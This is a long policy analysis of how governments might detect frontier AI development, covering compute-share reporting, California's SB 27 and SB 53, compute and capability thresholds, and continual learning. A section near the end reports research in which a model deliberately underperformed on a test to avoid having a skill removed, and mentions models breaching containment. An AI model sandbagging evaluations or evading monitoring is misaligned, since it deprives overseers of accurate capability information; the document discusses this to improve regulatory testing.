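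Dean and Larsen worry most that a company may label capability research as something else, or get research done with computation outside its own records. They would have companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. Both can happen without a deliberate lie, because a team under pressure to keep a number low will tend to resolve doubtful cases in its own favor. Customer use is also a problem because work that looks like ordinary service can end up improving the next model. The log has a field for this, but the auditor has to check whether the company filled it in correctly.

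The random sample of projects gives some protection against mislabeling. If each draw is independent and a mislabeled project accounts for a share s of the computation being sampled, the chance that it appears at least once in n draws is:

1 − (1 − s)^n

With 30 draws, a project that accounts for 10% of that computation has a 96% chance of appearing, and one that accounts for 2% has a 45% chance. Someone must then recognize from a short description that the project is in the wrong category. The method is therefore good at exposing one large mislabeled project and much worse at exposing many small ones.

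Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure is not strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a much stronger reason to cheat. They claim that with additional measures an auditor could keep the error to about 6% even then, though this is an estimate for a system that nobody has built. If it means 6% of all the company's computation, the error would hardly matter in a report of 66%, but under a cap of 15% a company could be using 21%, or 40% more than the law allowed.

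Technical checks on what chips are doing might eventually reduce the error, but the tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert. For now, an auditor would depend mostly on documents, access to the company's systems and the company's fear of being caught. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or a new law with real penalties. They expect executives facing such penalties to check the numbers more carefully, although the penalties would not stop executives who intended to deceive.

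### Secrecy and cost

A report every two weeks could reveal a company's plans. Competitors might infer from a sudden rise in capability research that a large training run had begun, or from a large idle share that new machines were not working. Publishing the figures a few months late would reduce this problem but make them less useful as a warning. The company could instead send them to an authority immediately and publish them later. Lifland considers publication less essential than verification, so even a wholly confidential report would meet much of the need. But competitors could not then see for themselves whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, and being able to see this is one of the main benefits Larsen and Dean claim in their blog post (2026).

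The auditor's access is a bigger risk than the published percentages, because the logs point to a company's training code and datasets and include customers' conversations. A thief who broke into the auditor's systems could learn far more than a competitor could from the public report. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on the company's premises, take away only their conclusions, and open a conversation only when its log entry looked wrong, though these restrictions would make mistakes harder to find.

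Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost of keeping such a log. Companies that already track jobs for scheduling and billing have part of it, but few have reason to record the purpose of every job. Using AI to classify jobs by purpose would save labor, but the company might use its own model to classify its own research. The auditor would therefore need to repeat some of the classification with a different model or with people.

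### Senator Becker's bill

A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), would make a similar report compulsory. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

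SB 27 is a proposal that the legislature has not yet considered. The session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

| | Dean and Larsen's proposal | Becker's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two weeks, as an example | Monthly |
| Published split | Customers, safeguards, capability research, other research, idle | Risk mitigation, research and development, customers |
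| Who checks it | A third-party auditor | Independent evaluators |
| Limits on computation | A separate second step | In the same bill |

The bill's three categories would make a simpler report, but much would depend on how they are defined. An official would need to know which category a company had used for idle chips, research that serves two purposes, and customer conversations that it used in training.

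According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. Becker also said the cost of independent evaluation was still being determined.

The bill goes well beyond reporting. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives SB 53's incident reports, could limit the computation that companies use to build more capable systems and require them to devote a minimum share of their computation to reducing risk. It could also delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News reports that companies would face a cap and a waiting period, which the office would review every quarter, while Data Governance Signal describes limits that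 the office could choose to set. In *RTFB*, a reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that it could lead to a speed limit on AI progress and even absolute limits on how capable models may become.

Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he thinks AI may soon improve itself with little human help. He says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier because he would have feared that the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon has mixed feelings about the bill and worries about the use of caps on a fraction of a company's computation.

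### Measuring research and slowing it

A legislature could adopt the monthly reports without the limits. Larsen and Dean present the two as separate components, with the disclosures first and then a shift of computation away from capability research. In their second example, capability research's share of computation falls from 66% to 20%, and customers get 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal.

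Even people who want to slow AI disagree about how to do it.

- IFP, a think tank, would move computation away from automated AI research only after that research passed a threshold for severe risk.
- elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find caps about as good as, or slightly better than, rules that make companies wait before using new models for research. Ideally they would use both.
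- Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to ask whether extra computation for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In one scenario, taking it from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The probabilities are assumptions, but the result points away from Dean and Larsen's plan to give customers more.

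Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean in practice, and these disagreements support his complaint. They are also a good reason to begin with measurement, since all three approaches require knowing how much computation goes into research. A waiting period requires similar records, so that an inspector can confirm that no internal job is running a model the company may not yet use.

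Adding a cap would make the reports less trustworthy, because companies could get around it by mislabeling research. A year of reports without a cap would show how often auditors disagreed with companies and how much the published share changed when they did. Supporters of SB 27 would answer that AI is moving too fast for a trial year, an objection that doesn't concern the quality of the reports.

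A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. A company that cut capability research from 66% to 15% of its computation would be doing as much of it as before once it had 4.4 times as many chips. If its capacity doubled every seven months, as it has at the world's largest site, that would take about 15 months. The state office could compensate by lowering the cap every quarter, but only if the monthly reports included total chip-hours.

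## California's company test and the revision of fixed thresholds

A rule that requires companies to report on all their computation has to define which companies it covers. California's SB 53 already has a revenue test for companies, but it applies only to developers that have crossed the law's compute threshold.

### The two tests in SB 53

As in New York, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was also above $500 million, including the revenue of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls or that share an owner with it.

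| Model above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | None |
| Yes | No | Transparency report at release; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Yes | Yes | The same, plus a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments at release, quarterly summaries on internal use and an anonymous channel for employees |

The revenue test therefore determines which covered developers have the heavier duties, but it doesn't extend the law to a company with no model above the threshold. For example, Cursor's Composer 2.5 is probably below 10^26, so releasing it would create no duty in California however much Cursor earned.

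The revenue test also lags by up to a year. If a developer's sales rose from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, its heavier duties would start only in January 2028.

A compute threshold used to work fairly well as a company test, even without a revenue test. While progress came from bigger pre-training runs, regulators could follow the few companies buying the necessary resources (Caputo, 2025).

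### The argument for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models, partly because of weaknesses in compute counts. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small version of o1, almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, although it could outperform many leading models in mathematics and programming. They also expect states to define training compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

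Their more original point is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. A developer might also have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Using the two together could be dangerous even if each passed its own tests.

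Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. American regulators approve individual drugs, because a drug rarely becomes riskier through something its maker does after it goes on the market. A bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators largely supervise the bank. AI developers resemble banks in this respect, since they keep running and changing their products after the sale.

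Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or offering, so nobody would need to decide whether a modified model was "new". Between those reports, it might also have to report major decisions likely to bring a large gain in capability.

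This trigger would have worked in several of the earlier cases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, so the trigger would have covered the company when it announced o1. The company's unreleased prototype would have belonged in a regular report in 2026.

### Four difficult companies

A laboratory could spend $2 billion a year on research and sell nothing. If it trained a model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require a report at release but no safety framework or quarterly summaries. The spending trigger would cover it fully. Spending is the better measure here because investors can fund a laboratory for years before it has customers.

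The $1 billion figure is high, however. If the chips for a 10^26 run cost $70 million, as Heim and Koessler estimate, a company that spent money on nothing else could complete 14 such runs in a year without reaching it. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the number only as an illustration, and they mention that a law could apply to companies that meet either of two tests.

Companies might be able to avoid SB 53 by splitting a model's training between subsidiaries. The law adds up the revenue of affiliates, so a rich parent company can't stay under the revenue threshold by putting its models in a small subsidiary. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use, and this part of the definition does not mention affiliates. Suppose one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement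 learning. The total of 1.4 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but each company could argue that its own share was not.

Companies could split their spending in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have methods for treating related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. This is a reasonable answer, but a legislature could avoid the dispute by including affiliates in both tests from the start.

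Foreign developers of open-weight models are harder to cover. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold, so the model doesn't bring DeepSeek under the law, whatever the company's revenue. A spending trigger might apply to a company as large as Alibaba, but American officials would struggle to check its accounts, and they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

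A new company might find a cheaper method and, for $50 million, match the hacking ability of last year's best model. Neither SB 53 nor the spending trigger would cover it if its training compute stayed below 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves and concede that "we do not have any very good answer" for risks behind the frontier. They suggest a separate company-based rule if only a manageable number of firms are involved, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They maintain that the largest developers would still need special rules because some risks will appear at those companies first. That is a good defense of company-based rules as one part of a system, but the new company would still not have to report.

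They also describe a hybrid in which a company is covered once it trains one model above a compute threshold, and its duties then extend to its other activities. SB 53 matches this only in part, because its duties still concern models above 10^26 operations. A large developer's small reasoning model could therefore remain outside the law even though the company is covered.

### The six companies in the White House Accord

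The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a federal arrangement from September 2026, uses no numerical tests. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four parts. Developers should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, check alignment and block cyberattacks. A dedicated team should manage those controls, and an outside auditor should verify that they work. An independent board committee should then review the auditor's reports and oversee any repairs.

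The accord applies to these six companies because their executives agreed to sign it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the idea and circulated a draft before a White House lunch. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Because companies join by signing, the accord can cover a company whatever training method it uses, but any company can also decline, and the one-page text sets no penalties.

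The original text had no deadlines either. In December the six companies agreed to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

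An auditor inside the company could examine an unreleased model or a new scaffold that no compute threshold would reveal. But the accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's own board, so an official might learn nothing from them. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter system.

### Why a fixed number ages in two directions

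As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed threshold. If the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, as pre-training runs have in the past, they become ten times larger in about 18 months. A threshold that once covered only the most advanced models then covers many ordinary ones too. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would distract officials, who have little technical expertise to spare, from the systems that matter most.

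Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they reduce the computation needed to reach dangerous capabilities. If that computation halves every nine months, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today will take 10^26, the American threshold, in nine months and less after that.

Changing the threshold corrects one of these errors but makes the other worse, so a regulator has to decide which error matters more before judging whether the threshold is too high or too low.

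Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the first effect in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They gave these ranges for the total number of models above each threshold by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence:

| Threshold | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 by June 2025. If that count grows at a constant percentage rate to the 2028 range, it would reach about 54 to 86 models in December 2026. This is hard to check directly because leading developers seldom publish their training compute totals and the states' release reports do not have to include them.

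The evidence from individual developers is mixed. GPT-5 showed that a new flagship model doesn't always involve a larger training run. But if other software companies follow Cursor in doing their own training on open models, the number of companies above the European threshold could grow quickly, even if no more companies pre-train large models from scratch.

### Thresholds that follow the largest model

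A relative threshold moves with the largest training run so far. One version covers every model within a factor of ten of that run:

threshold = largest training run to date / 10

If Grok 4's estimated 2 × 10^26 operations were the record, a threshold set at one-tenth of the record would be 2 × 10^25, and OpenAI's o3, at about 1.1 × 10^25, would be exempt. A model trained with 10^27 operations would raise the threshold to 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above a fixed threshold would keep rising.

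A stable number of covered models would help an office with a small staff. But a developer may not know how much computation its competitors have used, so it could not tell before training whether it would have to report. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new threshold once a year and keeping existing duties for models that had already crossed an earlier one.

However, a relative threshold makes it even easier to miss dangerous models that need little computation to train. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold in a year while the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls 2.5-fold, the ratio between them grows about 11-fold. The unpublished US framework, which covers only state-of-the-art models, has a similar weakness.

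### Who can change the numbers

California, New York and the EU have given the job of revision to different bodies.

| Place | Who acts | What has to happen next | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations from 2027 | The legislature must pass an amendment | Still 10^26 |
| New York | Department of Financial Services makes rules | Public comment, then adoption | Still 10^26 |
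| EU | European Commission adopts a delegated act | Parliament and member governments have three months to object, which they can extend by three | Still 10^25 |

California's process is the slowest. If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agreed that year, the amendment would normally take effect in January 2028. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every nine months, it would fall 2.5-fold over that year. The department could also recommend changing the company tests, for example by replacing revenue with research spending.

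Singer, Ziosi and colleagues discuss early decisions, including which companies to cover, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*. They expect California's first choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Ball, who had argued for company-based rules the year before, served on the report's advisory group.

New York's regulator can act faster because it does not need a new legislative vote. But the legislature wrote the 10^26 threshold into the statute, and a developer might challenge a rule that changed that number.

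The Commission has the clearest authority to revise its threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the AI Act lets it do so and expressly mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission has not yet used that power. Legal authority to act quickly does not help much if officials cannot agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### The federal proposals

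In October 2026, David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25. He called the draft "Anthropic-written" and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies over time. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, which many startups can afford. But the threshold is still far from covering "most of Silicon Valley", since only twelve developers had disclosed models at that level by June 2025. A revenue or spending test could protect startups from the heaviest duties without raising the compute threshold. More of the capable smaller models would then stay subject to reporting, though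 some companies that pose little risk would have to file short reports.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, instead sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside organizations for continuing assessments. As in California, the law would not cover a developer of any size that had no model above the threshold.

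The bill's main improvement is that it would let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds by rule. Explicit permission from Congress matters because two changes in administrative law, discussed in the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, limit what agencies can do on their own. Federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance.

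The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, partly because the existing legal definitions may come to differ. Congress also has to decide whether a national standard should override state laws. If a national standard overrides them, California could lose its threshold soon after the Department of Technology makes its first recommendations.

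## Comparing the triggers across cases, future methods and arrival dates

The table below compares six kinds of trigger across the five routes to capability, for a leading developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and owns a cluster above the 2023 threshold. It uses the strongest version of each trigger: the EU's compute count, China's filing rule for releases, Ball and Ramakrishnan's company reports, a register of clusters, Dean and Larsen's log, and Arnold and Llerena's broader incident rule.

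"Fires" means a report about the model, the company or its chips is due no more than about two weeks after the company can first use the new capability. "Late" means the report is due later than that, and "misses" means the rule requires no report.

| Route to capability | Training compute | Release | Company | Cluster | Workload log | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Usually misses | Late | Fires | Fires | Fires | Late |
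| Inference scaling | Misses | Misses | Late | Fires | Fires | Late |
| Distillation | Misses | Late | Late | Fires | Fires | Late |
| Scaffolds | Misses | Late | Late | Fires | Misses | Late |
| Internal deployment | Fires, if the EU Act applies | Misses | Fires | Fires | Fires | Late |
| What the report contains | Number of operations | Test results, if the rule asks for them | New capabilities, as the company describes them | Location and speed | Share of chips used for research | What went wrong |

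The cluster trigger has the best record, but its reports are the least useful. A register would list the company's chips before any of the five routes produced anything, without showing what the chips were doing. The workload log has a similar weakness with inference scaling, because it records the extra tokens but not what they achieved.

Company reports come closest to answering all three questions. A developer would report a major training decision in advance and include a new scaffold or a larger token budget in its next regular report. The entry for scaffolds applies to those the developer built itself. If an outside company built the scaffold, the developer might have nothing to report.

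### Where triggers fail together

The American state laws require a release report only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the release trigger depends on the compute trigger. A distilled student model that stays below the compute threshold therefore avoids both.

In Europe, the Act excludes models used for research or prototyping. The exclusion also appears in springlex.netlify.app's *Annex XIII*, an unofficial copy of the criteria for designating models. If the exclusion covers an unreleased prototype, the developer doesn't have to file a compute notice or an incident report, and the European Commission can't designate the model. Huxiu expects regulators to respond by creating a "quasi-provider" category, with duties that begin during training and testing.

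The worst case is a small developer using a cheap method, because its spending, cluster and training compute all fall below the thresholds and it would not have to keep a log. Only the release and incident triggers could still apply. If the developer also doesn't release the model, authorities would learn about it only after it had caused harm and someone had traced the harm back to it.

### Measured capability as a trigger

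A rule could instead require a report when a model performs well enough on tests. The classified hacking benchmark in the US framework works this way, but only for companies that volunteer.

The EU Act already contains a capability trigger. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model has high-impact capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them. Read literally, the duty therefore also applies to a model below 10^25 FLOP that matches the most advanced models. In practice, a developer can calculate its training compute but has no official test for whether its model is capable enough.

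The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. The criteria in *Annex XIII* include benchmark results and how well the model learns new tasks. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, so a model that works unusually well in scaffolds could qualify. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, leaving out confidential information.

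There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model below 10^25. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, on November 23, the panel's experts, appointed in June 2026, were still scoping their first projects. They had contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, but the notice mentions no alert or designation.

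#### How a test could set the threshold

The fullest proposal for an official test comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research center. They would run each model on a basket of benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then combine the scores:

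S = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is the model's score on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds a few factors that explain most of the differences between models. In earlier research that the study cites, three factors explained 97% of the variation. A model has high-impact capabilities if its S is at least that of a reference model, which the authority chooses. The study uses GPT-4o as an example.

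This trigger would probably have fired for DeepSeek's R1, which the compute threshold missed. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks in the basket, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Even the 32-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 62.1%. By the 6 × P × D formula, the student's base model would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as many as V3 used. Results on the other benchmarks might have been less clear.

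A fixed reference model would become outdated, just as a fixed compute threshold does. If the reference kept improving, it would exempt models that match last year's best. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. The Act's definition is closer to a moving reference, because it compares each model with "the most advanced" ones.

General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger. Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model with unremarkable general scores may still be able to help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Vanschoren proposes adding tests for specific harms and running the expensive ones only on models that pass a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields. This controls costs, but a narrow hacking model with poor general scores might never be tested for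 hacking. Running a cheap hacking test on every model would reduce that risk. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

#### Who tests first

Somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether it needs reporting, and the authority normally doesn't have the developer's test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies also decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose those decisions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three European organizations complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify compute figures and test results.

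A low compute threshold could break this circle. The Commission already uses 10^23 FLOP to identify general-purpose models, and a rule could require developers of models above that threshold to run a short, standard set of tests and report only if the model scored well. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a 10^23 FLOP run cost about $70,000. Running AISI's cyber tasks five times each would cost about 5% of that. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that developers usually run general benchmarks anyway.

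Outsiders can sometimes supply the missing information. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Such teams could see results that a company had not yet decided to report.

Even so, a capability trigger cannot apply until a model exists, and testing then takes more time. In September 2026, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU's access was delayed by three months. A company can test unfinished versions during training, but those tests may miss abilities that appear abruptly, which *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2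 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that counts only complete successes, but complete successes also matter to an official deciding whether a model can carry out an attack.

#### When a model scores below its ability

A company can underestimate its own model by accident. AISI's tests and the ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a small token budget or a poor scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. A capability trigger therefore needs to specify the token budget, tools and number of attempts. Otherwise, two developers with identical models could honestly reach opposite conclusions about whether their models meet it.

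A company could also make its model underperform on purpose (sandbagging) to avoid the extra duties that a high score would bring. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest keeping some benchmarks private, which makes it harder to prepare a model for them.

The model itself may cause the low score. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test and let it read a document saying that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove the skill. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. This shows that a developer could run a test in good faith and get a score far below the model's ability, although the experiment made the incentive unusually obvious and tested a harmless skill. According to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about reports that new models are becoming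 harder to monitor.

Training compute is a useful check here because general test scores rise fairly predictably with its logarithm. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP scores like one trained with 10^24, an official has good reason to test it again. This check would not expose a model that did badly only on weapons questions, because one subject would barely affect the overall score.

### Models that keep learning after release

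The triggers depend on training ending. A model that learned continually would keep updating its weights while people used it, so it would have no final training run to count and no finished version to test.

Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. After release, it learns from 100 billion tokens of use a day, which adds 3 × 10^22 FLOP each day. It would cross the EU threshold after about 133 days and the US threshold after more than eight years. The EU rule counts this later training, so it could work reasonably well. But it would require notice only once, and the model would keep changing afterward.

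If each customer had a separate copy that learned from that customer's work, the compute would be spread among the copies. With 10,000 customers sharing those 100 billion tokens equally, each copy would gain only 3 × 10^18 FLOP a day and would never come near a threshold. One copy might still develop a dangerous capability, and the developer's release tests would no longer show what that copy could do.

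There is some evidence that products are moving this way. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Cursor described training its code-completion model on users' reactions and replacing it several times a day. The model is narrow, and people still release each new version. Companies also still release the leading general models as numbered versions, partly because they can test a fixed version before selling it. Scaffolds with good notes may reduce demand for continual learning, since an agent can remember a project without changing its weights.

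Regular company reports would handle continual learning best, provided they included repeated tests of the models in use and a sample of customers' copies. Dean and Larsen's log already has a field for customer use that feeds into training, so it would show how much learning was taking place.

### AI that needs little computation

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI could work like the brain, expects a harder case. Byrnes argues that a future kind of AI that learns like the brain, unlike today's language models, could reach human level using something like one consumer graphics card for both training and running. Byrnes also expects it to take little research to get from a version that looks unimpressive to one far more capable than people.

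By a rough calculation, this could put training well below the compute thresholds. Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by several orders of magnitude. At 10^14 operations per second, near the low end, thirty years of human learning would take about 10^23 operations, which is a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American one. A hundred H100s could perform that many operations in about a month. The same computing capacity in B300s would draw roughly 90 kilowatts, less than a fifth of the level at which data centers in the EU have to report their energy use.

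The main evidence for this view is the brain, which shows that general intelligence does not require a data center. People also learn from far less text than models such as DeepSeek's V3, which trained on more than anyone could read in a thousand lifetimes. But nobody has built a system of the kind Byrnes describes, and the strongest models still come from the companies with the most chips. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most on computation. A large company could also adopt a new method and apply far more computation to it than a small group could.

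Compute triggers would become less reliable even if Byrnes is wrong, because better methods steadily reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Brain-like AI would reduce it suddenly, and for the most advanced capabilities rather than those that existing models already have.

| Trigger | Continual learning | AI that needs little computation |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fires once at most | Misses |
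| Release | Fires once, then misses | Late |
| Company | Fires | Misses, unless a large company develops it |
| Cluster | Fires | Misses |
| Workload log | Fires | Misses, unless a large company develops it |
| Incident | Late | Late |
| Measured capability | Out of date unless repeated | Late, and only if someone tests |

No trigger takes effect in time for a small group with a low-compute method. A government could require researchers to register according to what they study, whatever the size of their computers, but this rule would cover many university laboratories and be hard to define before the method existed. Cloud providers' records would not cover a group that used its own hardware.

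### How the arrival date changes the design

Governments do not know how long they have before AI becomes transformative, meaning it changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests.

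The twenty-year gap between these dates overstates the disagreement. Legg and the institute's panel could both be right, because they were forecasting different levels of ability. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. The institute asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its median dates are conditional on this happening within the century.

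#### Two or three years

If transformative AI arrives by 2029, most of the useful information will come from laws that already exist, because new rules can take years to become enforceable. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, credits European lawmakers with rewriting the Act as general-purpose models emerged. But it took almost five years from November 2021, when Slovenia first raised the idea of treating such models separately, until the Commission could enforce the resulting rules in August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

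American states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year and a half after the legislature passed it. From that date to the end of 2029, a large developer would have to send New York twelve quarterly summaries on internal use. If California passed Senator Becker's bill in 2027, the monthly reports would probably begin in 2028, early enough to be of some use.

Staff numbers would change little over such a period. The AI Office employs more than 125 people, and the 2024 plan was for just over 140. Its evaluation unit has 36 people. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters for the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. That would leave two to seven evaluators for each provider.

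The fastest improvement would therefore be for the AI Office to ask better questions under its existing powers. It sent its first formal requests 22 days after gaining that authority. It could ask the largest developers for their best test results at several token budgets, a list of the models their staff use and the total chip-hours spent on research. A company might dispute whether the Act covers some of these requests, especially those about unreleased models, but the office could have most of the answers within months.

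#### Several decades

Twenty years would leave time to repeat the EU's five-year process about four times, so a weak first rule would matter less as long as somebody can replace it. Epoch AI explains why revising the threshold would not be enough. If better pre-training methods were the only change, officials could adjust the threshold from time to time, but developers keep finding new sources of capability, and nobody knows in advance how much each one adds.

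Research cited in the law-journal article suggests that training compute could also stop growing at some point between 2030 and 2040. The number of frontier models covered by a fixed threshold would then stop rising, while better methods would continue to let developers reach old capabilities with less compute than the threshold. An authority might then have to start lowering its threshold after ten years of raising it.

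### Choices that suit both dates and choices that do not

Three measures would be useful within a year and would still make sense after the next change in method: regular company reports with test results, protection for employees who report problems, and a duty to report dangerous failures before anyone is hurt. Companies should also keep their raw job records for several years, because a regulator that saved only today's categories could not later count a kind of training that nobody had thought to ask about.

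Other choices help for one arrival date but hurt for the other. The office has 36 evaluators, and any time they put into designing better benchmarks leaves less for examining the models already in use. If transformative AI is two years away, the office should use the imperfect tests it has. If it is twenty years away, research on measurement is far more valuable, because every later rule based on capability will depend on it.

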